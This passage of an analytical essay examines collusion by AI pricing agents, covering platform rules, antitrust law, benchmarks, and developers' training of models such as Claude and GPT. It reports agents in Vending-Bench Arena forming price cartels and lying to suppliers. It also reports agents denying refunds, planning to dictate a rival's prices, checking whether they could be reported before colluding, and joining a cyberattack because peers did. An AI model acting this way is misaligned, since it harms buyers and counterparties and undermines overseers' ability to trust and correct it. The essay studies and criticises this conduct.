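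Idowu and colleagues list further ways to abuse such schemes. Agents could file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards. A company could replace a penalised agent with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record. The schemes also have a limitation: a program that has learned to charge high prices without any internal representation of collusion has nothing to report.

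Under a 2023 proposal by Banerjee, described by Idowu and colleagues, a regulator encourages price cuts without requiring confessions. It guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but pays only if the others cut theirs to punish it. Because punishment no longer threatens the first seller's revenue, every seller wants to cut first, and in theory prices fall without the regulator paying anything. But if the regulator mistook ordinary competition for punishment, it would subsidise sellers for revenue they lost to that competition.

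### Platform rules that favour price-cutters

An oil seller cheats by lowering its price, whereas a haulier cheats by raising it. A rule that favours low prices therefore encourages cheating in the oil market and discourages it in the hauliers' market.

*Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies two such rules. Under the simpler one, the platform shows customers only the cheapest sellers. If the sellers compete, their prices fall to cost, and buyers gain as long as they see more than about 37% of the products. But if the sellers are patient enough to sustain a full cartel, the rule always hurts buyers, because the cartel lowers its price too little to make up for the smaller choice.

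The second rule protects a seller that cuts its price from punishment. The cheapest seller gets all the customers and keeps them in later rounds, as long as it does not raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a set margin.

Suppose the town buys its oil through a platform that sets this margin at $32. One seller charges just under $60, takes every customer for a week, and then lowers its price to $32. To win the customers back, its rival would have to charge less than zero. At $32, the price-cutter earns 12 × 68 = $816 a week, more than the $800 it earned in the cartel. Since either seller could do this, the cartel cannot last, however patient they are. In Johnson and colleagues' model, competition to become the protected seller then pushes the price down to cost.

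They also simulated both rules with two Q-learning sellers. When the products were fairly different, the simple rule reduced consumer surplus by about 7%, while the protective rule raised it by up to 25%. When the products were close substitutes, the simple rule raised it by about 35% and the protective rule by about 75%. The results depended on the programs' learning settings. When the products were fairly different and the rules applied to 70% of customers, the simple rule helped buyers in 13% of the settings and the protective rule in 68%. With three sellers, these figures were 0% and 98%.

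The protective rule was much less effective when the platform applied it to every customer. A seller without the protected place then sold nothing at a wide range of prices, so its pricing program had little to learn from. Programs that kept track of which seller had the protected place did better, and consumer surplus rose by up to 50% even with the more varied products. Johnson and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms explain their rules clearly to sellers.

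Another drawback of a wide margin is that it can protect a seller from much cheaper newcomers. With a margin of $32, a seller that charged $50 would keep its customers even if a newcomer offered oil at $20. In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) accept that an effective rule may have to treat sellers unequally and take their past prices into account. They add that such rules make it harder for programs to share a cartel's profit by taking turns to serve customers.

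A platform also has to set its rule without knowing the sellers' costs. In *Stackelberg POMDP*, Gerstgrasser, Brero and colleagues (2022) trained software to choose which sellers to display when costs could be high or low. In the October 2026 version of their paper, the learned rules gave buyers 8.4% more surplus on average than the best fixed price cap. A rule simple enough to write by hand gave buyers about 14% more than the cap. It shows both sellers when their prices are low, only the cheaper one when they are higher, and neither above a ceiling. The two Q-learning sellers in these tests had the same cost as each other, so the results are weak evidence about markets where one seller is much more efficient.

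Platforms may not want lower prices. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) points out that a monopoly platform that takes a commission on sales has a direct incentive to keep prices high. It also examines features of pricing tools that might encourage collusion, such as warnings about price wars and default settings that match rivals' prices. In Johnson and colleagues' simulations, the protective rule reduced revenue per customer. To break even, a platform would need each 1% gain in consumer surplus to attract about 0.3% more customers when products are close substitutes, and 2% more when products are more varied.

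### Complaints and payments for harm

A platform could hide each seller's prices from its rivals only after enough buyers complain. The oil households would have reason to complain but the hauliers' customers would not, so complaints can help the platform hide prices only where cooperation harms outsiders. The platform still has to check who is complaining and why. A third haulier that loses business to the other two might complain because their customers pay less. The households lose an average of only $1.20 a week each, so few would complain unless it took almost no effort or one agent could do it for many of them.

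The platform could also charge sellers for the harm they do. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested this in Fish and colleagues' market, with two agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the agents' instructions lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to that level, even with the instructions that had produced the highest prices.

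This remedy had less overpricing to correct than it would have had with GPT-4. Before any remedy, the instructions that produced the highest prices led to prices above the competitive level in 16 of 21 runs, but above the monopoly level in only one. Garra also tested only one model.

The effect of damages also depends on how they are measured. If the oil sellers expected to repay half of the extra money that households pay, they would keep half of their profit at any price, so $60 would still be the most profitable price. If they expected to repay half of the households' whole loss, including the surplus lost on oil that households no longer buy, the most profitable price would fall to about $47. Damages measured from production cost would also penalise the hauliers, whose cooperation lowers the price.

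### A competitor paid for by buyers

A new competitor can break up a cartel that has lasted for years. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile phone market, where three operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. The three then launched their own low-cost brands.

The oil households lose $2,400 a week, so they could afford to attract a third seller. If they promised to buy all their oil from it for a year at $25 a drum, they would buy 75 drums and gain about $2,000 in surplus each week, and the newcomer would earn $375 a week towards its lorries. The promise has to be binding, or households would switch back as soon as the old sellers cut their prices to drive the newcomer out.

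New competitors would not hurt the hauliers' customers, even if their entry ended the hauliers' cooperation. If competition pushed the price of one half of the route down to its cost of $10, the haulier on the other half would charge $50, so customers would still pay $60 in total.

In Garra's experiment, adding an active third seller that behaved at random lowered prices more than the warning or the damages did. Prices fell below the level that theory predicts for competition with such a seller. But a seller that behaves at random would probably lose money, so buyers would have to cover its losses.

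A competitor that pursues profit may prefer to join the cartel. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, showed how it could do this without anyone's agreement. They used three older Q-learning programs that had stopped learning. One firm tried different prices until it knew how its rival's program responded, then chose the sequence of prices that earned it the most. Against one of the programs, it earned 0.600 a round while its rival earned nothing.

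A company that earned nothing would soon replace its program, so the firm could do better in the long run by choosing prices that led the rival's program to keep its price high, earning each of them 0.300. Rocher and colleagues' method depends on a rival that follows a fixed rule, and a language model whose strategy changes would be harder to predict. Still, buyers who pay for a newcomer should fix its price in the contract rather than just tell it to maximise profit.

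### Benchmarks that count harm to outsiders

If a designer weakens reciprocity, the hauliers may need another way to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues tested mediation and contracts. With mediation, agents can let a third party choose their moves according to a public plan, such as cooperating only if the other agent has also handed over its decision. With contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. Mediation scored 0.70 and contracts 0.80, compared with 0.59 for repeated play. When the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, all three scored at least 0.99.

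The hauliers could sign a contract under which whichever one raises its price pays the other. A platform can read such a contract before enforcing it, and refuse to enforce one that compensates an oil seller when its rival undercuts it. It can't do the same with tacit reciprocity, because there is no document to check. Mediation could also serve a cartel, since two oil sellers could let the same service set their prices.

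Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation can be collusion when the agents disregard everyone else, and recommend using their research with caution. Their scores count only the players' payoffs, so they can't be used to detect collusion of this kind. The oil sellers and the hauliers would both score 1 for charging $60, although buyers lose in one market and gain in the other. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde writes that evaluators should also ask who benefits and who is made worse off, and says that work on harm to third parties is ongoing.

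Some benchmarks already measure part of this harm. *Colosseum* (2026) measures how much worse a whole system of agents performs when some of them form a coalition, but this doesn't show how people outside the system fare. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) measures harm to a party not involved in the cooperation. Its agents worked on separate tasks in shared software and sometimes did each other favours when the usual reviewer was unavailable. In tasks where a careless favour could damage an absent team's work, 44% of completed favours did so, although a safe alternative always existed. The paper contrasts a ban on all unreviewed favours with a rule that allows those a reliable check has shown to be safe, but it doesn't test the second rule.

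Tewolde also proposes "mechanism cards", which would list, for each way of sustaining cooperation, what it requires, what it guarantees and which safety failures testers have seen. A card for a measure against collusion could also show how much buyers gain or lose in markets like the two here. If hiding prices ended cooperation in both, the card would show a gain of $2,400 a week for the oil households and a loss of $444 for the hauliers' customers.

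## Making agents and their principals answerable to outsiders

Platform rules won't stop every cartel, so someone has to answer to the oil households for the remaining harm. Under a loyalty rule, an agent does what is best for its principal within the law, and legislators, courts and competition authorities protect everyone else. A harm rule requires the agent to refuse to harm outsiders, even when the harm would be legal.

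### Loyalty within the law or a duty not to harm

Competition provides the best argument for loyalty. Suppose both oil sellers charge $60 and one agent considers charging $59.99. Its principal would gain almost $800 a week, the rival would lose $800, and the households would save about 40 cents between them. An agent that weighed everyone's interests equally and considered only this one cut would see little reason to make it. Yet undercutting eventually brings the price down to $20, which is why Heath accepts that competitors may treat each other in ways that would be unkind elsewhere. A loyal agent has a clear reason to undercut, provided the law deters it from colluding instead.

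A loyal agent also has fewer judgments to make than one with a harm rule. To apply such a rule, the oil sellers' agents would need to know what heating is worth to each household and how much damage the smoke does, and they don't. When insiders gain more than outsiders lose, as with the shared depot, people disagree about whether to allow the cooperation. Legislators can settle that question in public, whereas an agent with a harm rule would settle it by the values its developer gave it.

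The argument for a harm rule starts from gaps in the law. In *A Market Failures Approach to Business Ethics* (2004), Heath argues that the law can't catch every way of profiting from a market's defects because it is too blunt and too costly to enforce. He concludes that managers should refrain from some legal ways of making money, such as exploiting what customers don't know. In his view, they should also take price levels as given. Two sellers that keep a price up by threatening each other break that rule even if they never communicate.

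AI agents could widen these gaps, since they can reach high prices without an agreement and change prices many times before an authority checks them. But how a developer trains its model affects every market where the model is used. If that training made the model reliably refuse to collude, it would protect buyers even in markets too small for any authority to investigate.

A harm rule still has to be simple enough for an agent to follow. Taken literally, Heath's rule on prices would forbid the hauliers' joint price, even though their customers gain $444 a week from it. A narrower rule would forbid an agent to punish price cuts. After a rival's cut, the agent would charge whatever earned it the most that week, as an ordinary competitor would. This would remove the threat that holds the oil cartel together. It would still allow the hauliers' joint price, because a haulier cheats by raising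 its price. The agent could follow the rule without knowing anything about the households, but the rule would not stop prices that stay high for reasons other than reciprocity.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, and is used in training them. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic leans towards the harm rule. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people. It asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation, without representing that side's interests. It also asks Claude not to go along with other agents, including copies of itself, that drift towards something harmful.

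OpenAI leans towards loyalty to principals. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, it tells its models to follow developers' and users' instructions within limits it sets, and forbids illegal actions. It also tells them not to adopt additional goals, such as enforcing law or morality on their own initiative.

Both documents suggest that a model should refuse to join an explicit cartel. They differ when two agents keep prices high without communicating, which is often legal. When it is legal, a model that followed Anthropic's text should still consider what the households lose. A model that followed OpenAI's would have no legal reason to refuse, so it would refuse only if one of OpenAI's other limits on harm applied.

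Published rules don't show how a model behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a test of how well the model follows the constitution. Another AI model invented about 25 scenarios for each of 40 areas of the text, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded the roughly 1,000 resulting conversations on 15 dimensions. Opus 4.8 was the best of four Claude models, or statistically tied with the best, on every dimension.

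Yet Opus 4.8 joined price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. None of the 15 dimensions separately measures harm to people outside the conversation. Harm avoidance comes closest. Another dimension covers conflicting instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that deploy Claude, and its users, all of whom Anthropic counts as principals. The scenarios were also simulated conversations, so a good score is weak evidence about how the model treats buyers over a year of trading.

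### Collusion without an agreement

Under the loyalty rule, outsiders depend mostly on the law for protection. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so courts look for an agreement. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the Supreme Court said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), it held that plaintiffs can't bring a conspiracy case to trial by alleging only that companies behaved alike. They must also allege facts that suggest an agreement.

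The households lose $2,400 a week whether the two oil agents email each other about a price floor or only watch each other's posted prices. The emails would give the households' lawyers evidence to show a court, but without them the households probably have no case.

This gap had a practical reason. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court could hardly order a company to ignore its rivals when setting prices. Software weakens this objection, because a court can order a company to change a program or its instructions. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law should prohibit pricing programs that reward or punish rivals in ways that keep prices high, with or without an agreement. An authority would test the program, for example by feeding it a rival's price cut and recording the response. Arslan and colleagues' results suggest that such a test would need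 care, since ordinary competition explained much of the apparent punishment in their experiments.

European Union law reaches somewhat further, because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In *Dyestuffs* (1972), the European Court of Justice defined these as coordination in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Companies may still adapt intelligently to what their rivals do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

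The difference matters most when an agent receives a proposal and doesn't answer it. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts and applied the cap through its software. The court held that national courts could presume that agencies aware of the message had taken part, unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it or had other evidence to the contrary. By the same reasoning, an oil seller whose agent read a rival's proposal and silently matched the price could be held liable in Europe. If neither agent sent a message, European households would face much the same difficulty as American ones.

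In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, Neves and Bussmann, who work for a data project at Brazil's competition authority, had language models set prices for two companies with similar products. Prices settled above the competitive level even though the agents could not communicate and nobody had told them to collude. When the agents could communicate, some voiced concern about collusion.

In their market, each unit costs $2 to supply, assuming the currency is dollars. The competitive price is $6 and the cartel price is $8. Each company sells 1,400 − 200p + 100r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. At $6, each sells 800 units and makes a profit of $3,200. At $8, each sells 600 units and makes $3,600. A full cartel would gain the companies $800 in total and cost buyers $2,800. The agents could do harm without reaching the full cartel price, and Neves and Bussmann warn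 that purely automated collusion is hard to address under current competition law.

### New rules for shared pricing software

American cases have focused on companies that use the same pricing software, because a shared supplier gives courts and legislators something more definite to regulate than two separate agents do.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued over software that recommended room prices to hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The trial court found no plausible agreement among the hotels to use it. They had bought it at different times and could reject its recommendations, and the guests did not allege that it pooled the hotels' confidential data. On appeal, the guests argued instead that the hotels' separate licences with the supplier together restrained trade, but the Ninth Circuit rejected this in August 2025. So buying the same pricing software as a rival is not enough to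 break antitrust law, at least in that court's territory.

RealPage's rent software gave the government a stronger case because it used confidential data from competing landlords. The Justice Department sued in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. The settlement would bar RealPage from using rivals' current confidential data to recommend rents, and from training its models on such data less than 12 months old. RealPage would also have to change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid the government no fine. The settlement addresses the exchange of information, but it would not stop separate agents from coordinating through public rents.

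California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, including public data, to influence prices. The law forbids people to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or to coerce others into adopting the prices it recommends. It also makes cases easier to start under California's antitrust law, since plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, but they still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion to win. Two oil sellers whose agents run on the same model might count as users of a common algorithm, but if neither coerces the other, the households would still need evidence of an agreement.

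New York went further for rented homes. Its law, in force since 15 December 2025, forbids landlords to set rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses data from several landlords. It covers public as well as confidential data, and applies to landlords who act knowingly or recklessly. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it restricted free speech. Under such a ban, tenants don't have to prove that landlords made an agreement. But the ban also covers software that fills empty flats by responding faster to falling demand. Such software lowered rents in Seattle in 2009. The ban also applies only to housing, so it would not protect people who buy oil.

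### When nobody told the agent to collude

Suppose an oil company tells its AI agent to maximise profit, and the agent fixes prices with a rival by email. The managers find out a year later. American courts hold companies responsible for what employees do within their jobs, even against orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland threatened to stop buying from suppliers that did not pay into a fund to promote the city. Hilton's policy forbade this, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction.

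Courts have not yet settled whether two programs, which are not employees, can form the agreement that the Sherman Act requires. In commercial law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows two companies' programs to form a binding contract even if no person knew of it. It would be odd if a company could enforce a purchase that its agent made by email but disown a price agreement that the same agent made the same way.

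European law is clearer. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a company is liable for an outside contractor's collusion if the company directed or controlled the contractor, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the collusion and accepted the risk. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as remaining under its user's control. Now that the Vending-Bench Arena results are published, a company that tells an agent that only its bank balance matters will also find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen a cartel.

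These rules determine who is liable for an offence, but they don't make tacit collusion an offence. The developer's liability is also less certain. RealPage designed its product for setting rents, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may not know which customers use it to sell oil.

Federal law lets households that buy directly from a cartel claim three times the overcharge. The oil cartel overcharges them by $1,600 a week, so the sellers would owe $4,800 for each week, twice the households' total loss. Each seller earns $800 a week from the cartel and would owe $2,400 if they split the damages equally, so the cartel would stop being worthwhile once the chance of having to pay exceeded one in three.

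The money would not reach everyone who lost. Households that turned their heating down cannot base a claim on heating they did not buy. In *Kone* (2014), the Court of Justice allowed customers of sellers outside a cartel to claim damages from its members, but many American courts have rejected such claims. The overcharge also averages only 80 cents a week for each of the 2,000 households, so hardly anyone would sue without a class action or a public authority to bring the case.

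Jurcys and Fenwick recommend supervising agents both before and after they cause harm, through legal rules, technical protocols and an institution that oversees the whole market. Such an institution has to hear from people other than the agents. In the July games in Vending-Bench Arena, only the agents could complain, by emailing their management. The management always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of TechCrunch's report on the games.

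GPT-5.6 Sol broke the price floor it shared with Claude Opus 5, and when Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5. Opus 5 had earlier decided not to report Sol because it considered undercutting to be competition, not fraud. Management never intervened, but granting Sol's request would have meant punishing a price cut. The buyers had no way to complain about the price floor.

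### Training an agent not to collude

A harm rule works only if developers can train models to follow it. Anthropic made the best-documented attempt to correct this kind of behaviour when it trained Claude Opus 4.8. It had found that training Opus 4.7 on business skills and on resisting hostile agents inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and it left that training out of Opus 4.8.

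Andon Labs found none of the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour it had seen in recent Claude models, such as lying about refunds or using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Price-fixing became less frequent but continued.

Anderson goes further, writing that Anthropic had traced cartels, threats and refused refunds to this training, and that the behaviours disappeared without it. Andon Labs' own report contradicts this for price-fixing. Anthropic's account of the training mentions dishonesty but not cartels. Anthropic also reports that Andon Labs found no clear instances of the earlier concerning behaviour, but that finding comes from Vending-Bench 2, where an agent has no rival to fix prices with.

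The evidence that the training encouraged cartels is therefore weaker than the evidence that it encouraged dishonesty. The two models may have differed in other ways, so even the link with dishonesty rests on Anthropic's own investigation rather than on a comparison of the models. A stronger test would be to take two copies of one model, give only one of them the business training, and run both against the same opponents in the Arena.

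Such training could teach a model to treat everyone it deals with as an opponent if it earns more reward whenever it gets a better price or avoids being cheated. Anderson doubts that developers can solve this by having another model watch for misconduct during training. As long as cheating brings more reward, the agent has reason to cheat less visibly.

Leaving the training out made the agent easier to exploit. Suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 may quote unreasonable prices or try to trick the agent, and Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 spent more than $9,000 on a worthless "membership" upgrade. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

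| Average final balance, running a machine alone | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |
| High reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |

Anthropic attributes the lower earnings to weaker bargaining and greater susceptibility to scams. But the gap depends heavily on how much the models reason. Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8, which produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, had to condense its memory more often and so forgot more. So the 73% difference probably overstates how much the missing training reduced earnings. None of the difference comes from refusing to collude, because these runs had no competitors.

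An agent that refuses to harm outsiders also needs to resist other agents, and the discarded training was partly meant to teach this. Anderson describes OpenAI agents that continued a real cyberattack partly because their peers were doing it. OpenAI, Anderson reports, blames training in which agents learned to work under another agent's direction. In May, Anthropic said it was working on training to restore business ability while keeping the model ethical. A month later, Claude Fable 5 again lied to a supplier about a competing quote, and Andon Labs found it planning to make a rival dependent on its supplies so it could dictate the rival's prices.

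### Refusing one named offence

Claude Opus 5.5 refused to collude but still lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds. It told one supplier that it had bought from its previous distributor for months, although Andon Labs says it was about three weeks. This looks more like avoiding a particular offence than caring about the people its actions affect. The constitution's standard of honesty towards the other side in a negotiation would also rule out these lies.

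Before joining one cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether somebody might report it, noted that the simulation had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, and found no rule against tacit price coordination. It concluded that coordination was "a business strategy" and accepted. In another case it declined because collusion was "probably against the rules". In both cases, Andon Labs' excerpts of its reasoning show the agent looking for a prohibition, but don't show it considering what customers would pay.

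The households don't care why an agent refuses, since they save the same $2,400 a week. The reason matters for predicting what the agent will do when the offence has another name or nobody is watching. A tester could compare its answers to four proposals:

| Proposal | Effect on buyers | An agent that avoids only the named offence | An agent that considers outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the price of oil | Harm | Refuses | Refuses |
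| "Stabilise the market" at the same price | Harm | May accept | Refuses |
| Match a high price without any message | Harm | May accept | Refuses |
| Lower the hauliers' combined price | Benefit | May refuse | Accepts |

The last row is needed because an agent could pass the others by refusing to discuss prices at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a similar mistake in Zeng and Rudzicz's study by rejecting fair tools along with unfair ones. The second row is based on the behavior of Fable 5, which condemned price-fixing and later considered it under a milder name.

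General safety assessments don't replace such a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties compared with Fable 5. But that finding comes from an assessment of much larger risks, and Fable 5 had itself formed cartels.

### What refusing costs the principal

If refusing to collude always cost money, companies would have a reason to avoid agents that refused. In the oil market, the cost depends on whether the cartel can survive without the company that refuses.

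With only two sellers, a company usually earns less by refusing to collude than by joining a cartel. If it refuses and undercuts its rival, it earns almost $1,600 in the first week, but the price then falls to $20 and both companies earn nothing. Over a year, it earns about $40,000 less than it would have in a lasting cartel. But if the rival's agent keeps charging $60 regardless, the company that refuses earns almost $1,600 every week, twice its share of the cartel's profit. Lee's price leaders, which earned less than their followers, were a milder version of such a rival.

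With three sellers, a company can earn more by refusing to join the cartel, even if the others act sensibly. Suppose the third company can deliver only 20 drums a week and can always charge slightly less than the other two. It sells its 20 drums to the households that value them most. The other two can then sell 80 − p drums at a price of p, and they earn the most by charging $50, which gives them $900 between them. The third company charges just under $50 and earns almost $600, compared with the $533 it would have earned as an equal member of the cartel.

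| Case | Weekly profit if the company cooperates | Weekly profit if it refuses | Buyers' price after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two oil sellers, rival starts a lasting price war | 800 | 1,600 once, then 0 | 20 after the first week |
| Two oil sellers, rival never reacts | 800 | 1,600 | Just under 60 |
| Three oil sellers, refuser can deliver 20 drums | 533 | 600 | About 50 |
| Two hauliers | 800 | 711 | 73.33 |

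An agent's refusal to cooperate earns its company the most when it helps buyers the least. A price war saves the households $2,400 a week at the refusing company's expense, but if the rival doesn't respond, the price stays close to $60 and the refusing company profits. In the hauliers' market, an agent that refuses to cooperate costs both its principal and the customers money.

Undercutting can pay quickly in the Arena. Сизов reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight when GPT-5.6 Sol cut its price by one cent. In June, according to Andon Labs, GPT-5.5 accepted none of Fable 5's cartel proposals and still finished ahead of it. This shows that an agent can refuse to collude and beat one that colludes, but not that refusing raised GPT-5.5's profit, since GPT-5.5 may simply have been better at business.

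Results from vending machines that agents run alone can't be used to measure how much money an agent loses by refusing to join a cartel, but they are some evidence on whether an agent can earn well without lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied and had the highest average balance in Andon Labs' September comparison, $15,515. Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, about $1,950 less than Opus 5. Giving up cartels can't explain that difference, because each agent ran its machine alone, and the difference is smaller than the $2,094 margin Andon Labs gives for Opus 5's average.

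A tester could directly measure what refusing to collude costs a principal by running the same model against the same opponents twice, once with an instruction never to collude and once without, and comparing what the principal earns and what buyers pay. When refusing is expensive, as it would be for two oil sellers in a lasting cartel, a developer that trains its agents to refuse may lose customers to one that does not. Making every principal liable for collusion, whichever agent it uses, would reduce that disadvantage.
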